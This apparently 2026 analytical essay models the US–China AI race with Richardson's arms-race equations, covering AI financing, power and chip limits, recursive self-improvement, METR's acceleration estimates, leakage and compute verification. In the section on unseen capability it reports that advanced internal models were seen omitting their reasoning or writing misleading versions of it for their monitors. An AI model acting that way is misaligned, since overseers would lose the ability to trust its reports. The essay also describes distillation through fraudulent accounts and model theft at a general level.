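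Nvidia, by contrast, is very profitable. Its quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). But Nvidia's sales are mostly the capital spending of the companies above, so they measure what AI costs its builders and are no evidence that users are covering that cost.

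### How much of the investment AI income covers

*AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026) reports rough estimates by Robert Bittencourt of the investment firm Apollo. He calculates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $7 billion a year to own and run. Because the cloud company, the model developer and the seller of the finished product all need a profit, he thinks customers have to pay $20 billion a year for each gigawatt. With about 100 gigawatts in place by the end of 2028, AI would need revenue of $1.5 to $2 trillion a year. To get there, revenue would have to multiply by 2.3 to 2.6 in each of the next two years.

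Working backwards, this implies that AI now earns about $290 billion a year:

$1.5 trillion ÷ 2.3² ≈ $284 billion

$2 trillion ÷ 2.6² ≈ $296 billion

Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that the research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026. Current AI revenue would cover about 30% of that if all of it went to the infrastructure's owners. Gartner thinks they will receive no more than 30% of AI revenue, which would cover at most about 9% of the spending. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since a data centre bought this year will also earn money in later years.

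Forecasts that allow for this still show a shortfall, but they differ on its size. Gartner calculates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn a 12% return, and expects them to get at most 42% of that, or $3.6 trillion. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, expects AI to earn $660 billion in 2030, 85% of the nearly $780 billion it needs. Investors would then earn about 4%, roughly what risk-free government bonds pay. Bittencourt thinks the necessary growth is achievable, though harder to sustain as revenue increases.

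Two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, compare what six large companies have spent since 2024 with their AI revenue and find a gap of nearly $1 trillion. According to Peck, they conclude that AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple next year "and every year after that" for a decade. Tripling every year for a decade would multiply revenue by about 59,000, so they presumably mean that it has to reach three or four times its present level and stay there, which is difficult but possible.

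Suppose customers pay for 30% of the worked example's reinvestment of 0.25 per unit, and investors cover the shortfall. While the investors are willing, n is −0.05 and each side grows from 10 units to 42 in ten years. If the investors then leave, n drops to −0.225 and the resting level becomes 16. Each side goes from adding 4.1 units a year to losing 3.3, and is down to 30 units after another five years. For the race to continue without investors, customers would have to pay for at least 80% of the reinvestment. That threshold comes from the example's coefficients and is not an estimate for the real industry, but it shows that a race can sustain itself without customers covering all of the reinvestment.

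### The dispute over a bubble

Three years after the launch of ChatGPT, the economist Servaas Storm argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that investors would leave. One of his concerns is that companies in the industry pay one another. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents computing power from Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips too. Each seller records a sale, but none of these sales requires a customer outside the circle.

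The 2026 accounts give this argument some support. OpenAI's revenue covered 43% of its costs in the third quarter, so the rest had to come from somewhere other than its customers. When OpenAI rents computing power, the cloud company reports the payment as AI revenue, but much of that money came from investors. The cloud companies' total AI sales therefore exaggerate how far AI pays for itself.

Storm also thinks the capital markets are too small. He cites a JP Morgan projection that data centres would need about $700 billion in 2026, which companies could probably cover with their own cash and ordinary bonds, and more than $1.4 trillion in 2030, which would exceed what the capital markets can supply. Spending in 2026 is running ahead of that projection. Investors have been readier to fund Anthropic, which raised over $100 billion in a single sale, than OpenAI, which has had to give them more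 time to complete a $20 billion round.

Storm's prediction about customers has done worse. He expected that most AI companies would never make a profit because customers would be unwilling to pay enough for their rather modest services. Anthropic's revenue has since grown twelvefold in a year, and the company has had a profitable quarter. OpenAI's losses still fit his account.

Storm's point about how quickly chips age is harder to answer. He estimates that servers and related equipment lose 20 to 30% of their value each year. If x stands for computing hardware, this loss alone gives a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 to 0.3, about the same as in the worked example. Selling the hardware's services pays for the loss but does not reduce it. AI hardware may be a heavier burden than a warship, which could serve for decades.

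The ageing of chips also matters after a crash. L. Randall Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the internet bubble of the 1990s left cables that people later used, whereas he expects AI to leave waste. He thinks AI's financing looks more like the run-up to the 2008 crisis. If idle chips lost 25% of their value each year, they would be worth half as much after about two and a half years. A country that stopped investing could not rely on its existing chips for long, although its trained models and its researchers' knowledge would not wear out in the same way.

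An earlier forecast shows how uncertain these predictions are. *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a paper for the Brussels research institute Bruegel, started from about $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4 at the end of 2023. Costs were growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach $500 billion for each leading company by 2030, or $2.5 trillion for five of them. By 2035 the total would be $250 trillion, or 160% of world output, so Martens concluded that the growth could not last.

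On the same path, five companies would need about $60 billion of hardware in 2026. The five in Quiroz-Gutierrez's list plan to spend up to $828 billion, though this includes warehouses, rockets and computers for running models as well as training them. Spending has therefore risen far sooner than Martens expected, but is growing more slowly. The four largest cloud companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, whereas his method assumed 150%. Gartner expects yearly investment to approach $2 trillion by 2030, not far from his $2.5 trillion.

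By Martens's own figures, $2.5 trillion is 7% of world investment and only about 1.7% of world output, not 7% of output as he thought. That would be a heavy cost but not an impossible one. He also thought investment was likely to stall at $1 trillion, because companies would struggle to earn that back from one year's gain in productivity. But the gain would last longer than a year. If it lasted as long as the chips, about five years, an economy a fifth of the size could pay for the investment. Investment has now roughly reached $1 trillion, and the companies are short of cash but have not stopped investing.

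Martens suggests that AI companies might continue even at a loss because each fears missing an opportunity that its competitors will take, and because governments see AI as decisive for security. In Richardson's terms, a strong reaction can outweigh fatigue without removing it. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the company might need a government loan guarantee, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the country could not risk going backwards, though he later said he opposed bailing out individual companies. A guarantee would move the risk from shareholders to taxpayers, the people Richardson had in mind when he wrote about fatigue.

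### China's financing

Chinese companies have much less private money to spend than American ones. Alibaba's $53 billion over three years is about what Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China's third state chip fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), would cover three weeks of spending by the four largest American cloud companies. The House Homeland Security Committee found that state shareholders and subsidised compute help Chinese developers bear their losses, but this support does not make the developers profitable.

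Chinese developers also charge less. Storm puts the price of a million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) at $0.14 for DeepSeek's R1 and $7.50 for OpenAI's o1. Companies such as Airbnb that download Chinese models and run them themselves pay the developers nothing. Revenue therefore probably funds less of AI's growth in China than in the United States, so China's fatigue coefficient depends more on how long the state and large parent companies are willing to pay.

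This difference could stabilize the race, though at a high level. If only A's AI pays for itself, so that n is −0.05 for A and −0.3 for B, the race again has an equilibrium, at 160 units for A and 60 for B. The two sides would take more than a century to get close to it. Starting from 10 units each, A has 31.5 after ten years and B has 15. B's stock grows by half without any new income because A's customers have paid for more AI, which alarms B.

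### Falling prices

Cheap Chinese models also reduce what American companies can charge. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, but higher sales brought in about ten times as much, so lower prices slowed its revenue growth only a little. OpenAI's price cuts helped its revenue recover.

Using AI doesn't necessarily get cheaper when the price per token falls. Storm cites a 98% fall, from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.40 in August 2025. But he reports that a typical business query used fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 and about 22,000 by 2025. At those prices, the cost of a query roughly doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9 cents.

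If more AI on the market does push income down, the race can settle again. For example, if reinvestment starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.001 for every unit the two sides have in total, the race that had no limit settles at about 46 units each. In Richardson's model, a rival's warships only alarm a government into building more. A rival's AI does that too, but it also slows the building by taking customers from the companies that do it.

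### Electricity, chips and neighbours

Even a company with plenty of money needs electricity to run its chips. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). They used about 485 in 2025, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. The agency says limits include delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and capacity to package finished chips. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

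Some companies have already run into these limits. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it lacked money. Anthropic could get extra compute in the third quarter, but only at a much higher price.

Neighbours can also stop a data centre, as they did in some of the cases that Ferguson counted. On 18 July 2026, protesters across the United States demonstrated against data centres. Nationally, this resistance may grow as more data centres are built, much as Richardson imagined, but it can block a single project entirely.

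Shortages of power or chips do not behave like Richardson's fatigue. To see the difference, suppose that neither side can find electricity for more than 40 units. Up to that point, AI income keeps n at −0.05. The table compares this ceiling with a steady drag, n = −0.15, that also stops both sides at 40:

| Year | Level with steady drag | Units added a year | Level with a ceiling | Units added a year |
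|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 20.9 | 1.0 | 38.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 0.9 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 29.0 | 0.6 | 40 | 0 |

A build-up that hits a ceiling grows fastest just before it stops, whereas a steady drag slows it from the beginning and lets an observer anticipate the end. With a ceiling, an analyst who plotted growth against the level in year nine, as Richardson did for 1909 to 1913, would see runaway growth months before the race stopped. Compute prices would give a better warning, because scarce compute becomes expensive before it becomes unavailable.

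A ceiling also doesn't remove the pressure to build. At 40 units, each side would still add 4 a year if it had the electricity, so a new set of power stations would restart the race at full speed. Real electricity supplies grow gradually, so the race may continue at the rate the grid expands.

The United States and China also face different ceilings, because China has electricity to spare but too few advanced chips. This changes the effect of selling chips to a rival. If B received 10 extra units of AI under the steady drag, only about 3.4 would remain after ten years, because B's fatigue would make it build less. If a chip shortage holds B at 40, the same sale raises it to 50, and B stays there as long as it can replace the chips.

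## Whether AI research gains compound or leak to rivals

A company can use extra chips to research better AI as well as to run its existing AI, and AI systems now do part of that research. Cold War engineers learned from missile tests, but they couldn't use the missiles to design better ones. If AI speeds up AI research, each advance brings the next one sooner. This could favour whoever is ahead, although research results are hard to keep from rivals.

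### The growth equation

Ord's growth equation also describes research that feeds on itself, if A is the capability of the AI that does the research:

dA/dt = cA^p

The exponent p replaces the earlier r, and c again sets the pace. When A doubles, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and four times as fast if p is 2. The table starts from A = 1, with c = 0.1:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
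|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After one year the three cases are almost identical, and even after five an observer with noisy data might not be able to tell the first two apart.

The exponent p also determines whether a percentage lead shrinks, holds steady or grows. Suppose a follower moves along the same curve one year behind the leader. When the follower is at 1, the leader is 10 or 11% ahead whether p is 0.5, 1 or 2. Nine and a half years after the leader was at 1, it is 7% ahead if p is 0.5 and still 11% ahead if p is 1, but it has three times the follower's capability if p is 2.

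In Richardson's equations, research gains with p = 1 add c to the own-level coefficient n. In the worked example, reinvested income raises n from −0.3 to −0.05. Research with c = 0.25 then raises n to +0.2, at which both the levels and the difference between them grow without limit.

Any other exponent except zero breaks the linear form, because the help from each unit of AI then depends on how many units there are. In the original example, without reinvestment, two equal sides would follow:

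dx/dt = 2 − 0.2x + cx^p

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.25, the two sides settle at 14.8 units instead of 10. A larger c would raise that level, but the sides would still settle, because fatigue grows faster than the help from research. If p is 2 and c is 0.004, two sides that start at 10 units settle at 13.8, but two sides that start above about 36 never stop growing. If a burst of investment pushed both past 36, they would therefore keep growing even after the investment ended. Richardson's linear equations have no such tipping point, because the levels return to a stable resting point from any start when one exists.

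Ord traces the exponent to a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and β reflects that ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, L is the available compute multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. With compute held constant, this gives:

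p = 1 + λ − β

So p exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β, meaning extra AI labour speeds up research more than growing difficulty slows it down. If λ is 0.6, for example, p is 1.2 when β is 0.4 and 0.8 when β is 0.8. Ord points out that A in this version measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which may not be the same as an explosion in what AI can do.

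### How long one round of research takes

AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build the next, but the growth equation treats research as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it matters more than the exponent for whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where the curve would become infinite.

If p = 2 but improved AI becomes available only once a year, each year adds 0.1A² to capability. Capability is then 6.1 after ten years, 20 after twelve and over 16,000 after fifteen. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite in every year, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

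An asymptote requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to be finite. Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would have no limit, and computer speed would never reach infinity.

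In practice, each round of AI self-improvement probably has a minimum length. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of the whole, and the gains from improving it soon run out. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Ord therefore thinks it is plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, then continue exponentially at machine speed, and eventually level off.

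This makes an asymptote less likely but does not make the process safe. Research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade's progress every year, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. It would also be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. Monthly gains of 10%, 20% and 30%, for example, look explosive but would never reach an asymptote if the pattern continued. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

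### Whether compute or ideas are the bottleneck

How much AI can shorten a round depends on what is holding researchers up. More AI labour helps directly when the delay is in coming up with ideas and writing code, but when researchers are waiting for chips to run experiments on, adding AI researchers mostly makes the queue for chips longer.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

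speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling labour with the same compute makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Increasing labour alone a hundredfold makes progress less than 13 times as fast.

Even this may overstate the effect of labour, because the formula allows more labour to make up for any shortage of compute. Some research steps may not speed up at all. If those steps take a fifth of research time, AI that did everything else instantly would make research only five times as fast. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks and also names compute as a limit.

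The same report hints that chips are scarce. In August, security restrictions on OpenAI's most capable models, the Astra class, cut their use of chips for training and experiments by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, although the company might also have used the chips for less valuable work.

On the other side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, reads an outside investigation of Anthropic as showing no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check how hard the investigators looked or what they ruled out.

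The bottleneck in AI research has two opposite effects on a race between countries. If the bottleneck is ideas, research can compound quickly, but ideas are also the easiest thing for rivals to copy. If it is compute, research compounds more slowly, and a follower that copies an idea may still lack the chips to exploit it. By Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory with equal labour but 3.5 times less compute would progress at 57% of its rival's speed, which is close to Parrack's estimate for Chinese and American labs.

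### Measurements from 2026

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, carried out the outside investigation. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

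METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, is that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was lower, at 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

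METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar result. If labour and compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of the growth in speed, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Both estimates depend on assumptions about data that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

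The share matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

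Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one doubling of speed does not show that it compounds, because c in the growth equation could have doubled once while the exponent p stayed at 1. If points on the index behave like the logarithm of A, the line would then steepen once and stay straight, whereas with p above 1 it would keep getting steeper. METR's comparison has only one slope before October 2025 and one after, which is consistent with either case.

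OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks from its researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

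If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and checking the results took no time, 23% would make each researcher about 1.3 times as productive and 46% about 1.85 times. Neither condition holds. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The report also relies on an AI classifier to judge success, and warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such measures. By mid-August agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, but this does not mean that OpenAI's research was going four times as fast.

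Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Less than two months later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the company's recent models and the speed of their release. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Kavukcuoglu's claim and the October finding could both be true, since AI may have made a large contribution while other parts of the research became harder, leaving the overall trend unchanged. More frequent releases also do not necessarily mean faster improvement. The October finding deserves more weight because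 it comes from a formal assessment rather than an interview, though it may already be out of date.

OpenAI's agents are doing more research tasks, but people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's September report sorted the agents' output by kind of research work. Output of every kind increased between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. These figures reflect what researchers ask the agents to do, so they don't show how well the agents would plan if asked.

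Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company data to challenge forecasters' estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Extrapolations from benchmarks put that length at 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer research ability directly from benchmarks. It doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because ability can be low and still be rising twice as fast as before.

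Together, the measurements suggest that AI now does much of the work in AI research, while people still decide what to work on. That is enough to raise n, but none of the measurements shows that p is above 1.

### How an advance reaches rivals

Arbel and Tokson call AI knowledge "leaky" and argue that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Publication is the simplest channel. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also hire one another's researchers, who bring experience that never appeared in a paper. Open-weight models let outsiders build on the finished product, as DeepSeek did when it used Meta's Llama for smaller versions of its R1 model. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

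Even when a company keeps its methods secret, its releases can show rivals which approaches work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained the model, but the release settled the main question of whether the approach worked at scale. Competitors could then put their effort into a method they knew would succeed. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

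The full lag was longer than those four months, because OpenAI had developed o1 before releasing it. DeepSeek may also have learned less from the release than the short gap suggests, since researchers had long suspected that such models were possible and DeepSeek may have started work before it. Still, the episode shows that a leader's breakthrough can spare a follower from trying approaches that fail.

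Distillation is a more direct way to copy a model. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets much of the rival model's behaviour without paying for the experiments that produced it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had done this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on them, but its figures are specific, and it can count the accounts on its own service.

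Rivals can also steal models. Arbel and Tokson note that AI models sit in private companies' networked data centres and are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified facilities. Intruders have breached at least one major AI company and taken proprietary data. A stolen model would give a rival the leader's full capability at once, whereas distillation gives it an imperfect copy.

Some technologies have not leaked in this way. The lead in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that makes the most advanced chips, has lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to industrial capacity, huge investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can write down. They contrast these technologies with AI, whose advances spread through papers, online access and hiring. The contrast is weaker if compute is the bottleneck, because AI research then depends on chips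 made with the lithography that has been hard to copy.

### Leakage in Richardson's equations

Suppose A is ahead and B closes a share s of the gap each year by copying. B's equation becomes:

dy/dt = kx + ny + g + s(x − y)

The new term grows with the gap, so an advance by A now raises B's level in two ways, through alarm and through imitation. Collecting the terms in x and y gives:

dy/dt = (k + s)x + (n − s)y + g

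An analyst who fitted Richardson's original equations to B's build-up would mistake the effects of copying for fear and fatigue. If k is 0.1, fatigue is 0.3 and s is 0.2, the analyst would estimate a reaction coefficient of 0.3 and a fatigue coefficient of 0.5. A government that relied on those estimates might conclude that B was badly frightened and close to exhaustion, when the extra 0.2 in each coefficient came from B learning from published papers.

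The gap between the two sides now changes at this rate:

d(x − y)/dt = (n − k − s)(x − y)

With n at +0.2 and k at 0.1, the gap grows without leakage, stays constant if s is 0.1, and shrinks if s is larger. The table starts with A at 12 units and B at 8, as before:

| Leakage rate s | A after ten years | B after ten years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333.5 | 322.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 348.5 | 347.1 | 1.5 |

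Leakage nearly closes the gap between A and B, but both end up with more AI than they would have without it. B gains by copying A, and A then builds more because B is stronger. Whether the levels settle still depends only on n + k, so copying cannot stop them from growing without limit.

For a lead to survive, the leader needs an advantage that copying does not remove. One possibility is that its AI does more for research than the follower's does, perhaps because it has more chips on which to run experiments. If the leader's n is positive and exceeds the follower's by Δ, and neither side reacts to the other, the ratio of their levels eventually settles at:

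1 + Δ/s

With Δ at 0.2 and leakage s at 0.2, the leader ends up with twice as much capability as the follower. If s falls to 0.05, the leader ends up with five times as much. The lead lasts in both cases, but it has a limit as long as the follower keeps copying at a steady rate.

An exponent above 1 would remove that limit. If p is 2 and c is 0.1, a leader at 20 units adds 40 a year through its own research, while copying at s = 0.2 would add at most 4 to the follower. Copying would matter less as the leader approached an asymptote. Ord's argument about generation time therefore applies to leads as well as explosions. If rounds of research have a minimum length and growth becomes exponential again, leakage can again limit the leader's advantage, though perhaps at a very high multiple.

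Copying also takes time, and when research speeds up, the same delay leaves a follower's AI further behind in capability. Suppose a follower always needs four months to reproduce an advance. If the leader's research runs at 1.9 times its old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the leader makes nearly eight months' worth of old-pace progress in that time. At ten times the old pace, it makes more than three years' worth.

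Companies can reduce the leakage rate by publishing less, checking their customers more carefully and protecting their models better. Anthropic told METR that the redactions to its report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company can also keep its best model to itself, since rivals cannot distil a model without querying it.

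## Reacting to capability that cannot be seen

Foreign governments can't test a model that its owner keeps private. In Richardson's equations, A reacts to B's true level, y, but a real government can react only to its estimate of y. That estimate may be months late, or it may be biased, meaning consistently too high or too low. Lateness affects whether a race settles much less than bias does.

### Why AI capability is hard to estimate

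A missile needs a launcher and test flights, and other countries can watch for both. An AI model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and a third country has nothing to count.

The strongest models may also be ones that outsiders have never used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders know some of these models only by their results. An unreleased research version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. A foreign government can infer a minimum level of mathematical ability from such results, but little about how well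 a model can hack. Mills's sources are anonymous and she reports no measurements, so her article is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

Even full access to a model may not be enough to judge its capability. According to Mills, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models leave out their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If developers can misjudge their own models, an intelligence agency that has only published scores can misjudge them by more. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and the scores DeepSeek published made its model look closer to the frontier than CAISI's scores did.

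Engineers decide roughly how far a missile should fly before they build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's skills by testing it after training. Outsiders find out even later. Two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Epoch AI still could not establish in its review how much better the model was at finding software flaws in practice. A government deciding in April how alarmed to be would have had even less evidence.

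### Counting data centres and chips

Hardware is easier to find because a large data centre needs cooling equipment that most buildings lack, and satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds sites through news reports and satellite images, checks permits and company disclosures, and estimates each site's power and computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method to estimate a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

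Such an estimate could go wrong if the analyst assumed the wrong type of chip. H100s need roughly one megawatt per thousand chips, so an analyst who saw 170 megawatts at the same site and assumed it used H100s would estimate that it had 170,000 of them. That is about twice Epoch AI's figure, because Huawei's chips use more power for the same computing. Epoch AI avoids this mistake by also considering which chips Huawei has.

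Open sources cover only part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* started with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of all the computing power that chip makers had delivered. Coverage of China is thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, shows three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the question is unanswered and estimates the total in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working out how many chips China's models must need.

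Analysts can identify the owners of many more chips than they can locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to small companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. A million H100s could therefore escape reliable detection if spread over slightly more than 100 buildings.

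### What verification could show

Rival states could agree to let each other check their computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into showing that declared computing obeys the rules and showing that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. It proposes six kinds of evidence. Three come from equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

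Together these could establish which models, data and code a data centre had used, so that inspectors could run agreed tests on the models. That would come close to measuring capability itself. But little of this equipment has been built, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to cheat it until researchers make substantial progress on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method under development that would give raw evidence of how a cluster used its chips, though someone would still have to judge whether that use was allowed.

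Physical inspection is available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to nuclear inspections as a precedent, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the strictest audits, which would check for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on monitored chips can't rule out better algorithms being developed in a small secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Tracking new chips should stay practical for longer, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the fast memory they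 need. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for those made before the agreement. Their task would also get easier over time, because hidden chips would age as quickly as any others.

Even a perfect count of chips would leave capability uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a stand-in for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule about danger itself. This stand-in becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as they did in image recognition, then after three years a developer can stay within the limit and build what would have taken 16 times as much compute at the start.

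### Late information

Suppose that each side sees its rival's arms as they were τ years ago but feels the cost of its own at once:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by + h

To find out whether the resting point is still stable, consider a small disturbance that changes over time as e^(st). The disturbance dies out if the real part of s is negative, and an imaginary part makes it oscillate. Substituting it into the equations gives:

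(s + a)(s + b) = kl × e^(−2sτ)

If the disturbance does not die out, the real part of s is zero or more. The left side is then at least ab in size, because adding such an s to a positive number cannot bring that number closer to zero. The right side is at most kl in size, because the exponential cannot exceed 1 in size. When ab is greater than kl, the two sides can't be equal, so every disturbance dies out.

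Late information alone therefore cannot turn a stable Richardson race into a runaway, however long the delay. It only slows the approach to the resting point. In the worked example, the distance to that point halves every 3.5 years with immediate information, and eventually every 4.3 years with information that is two years old. Delay also cannot stop a race that is already running away, but it does slow the growth. With k at 0.4, a two-year delay cuts the long-run growth rate from 10% to 5.7% a year.

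The proof holds only if a and b are positive, so it does not apply once income and research gains outweigh fatigue. It also assumes that only information about the rival is delayed.

Faria and Martynyuk drop that last assumption. In their 2026 model, a side responds late to its own costs as well, and delay can then upset a race that would otherwise settle. For identical sides, their formula for the critical delay simplifies to:

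τ = π/(2(a + k))

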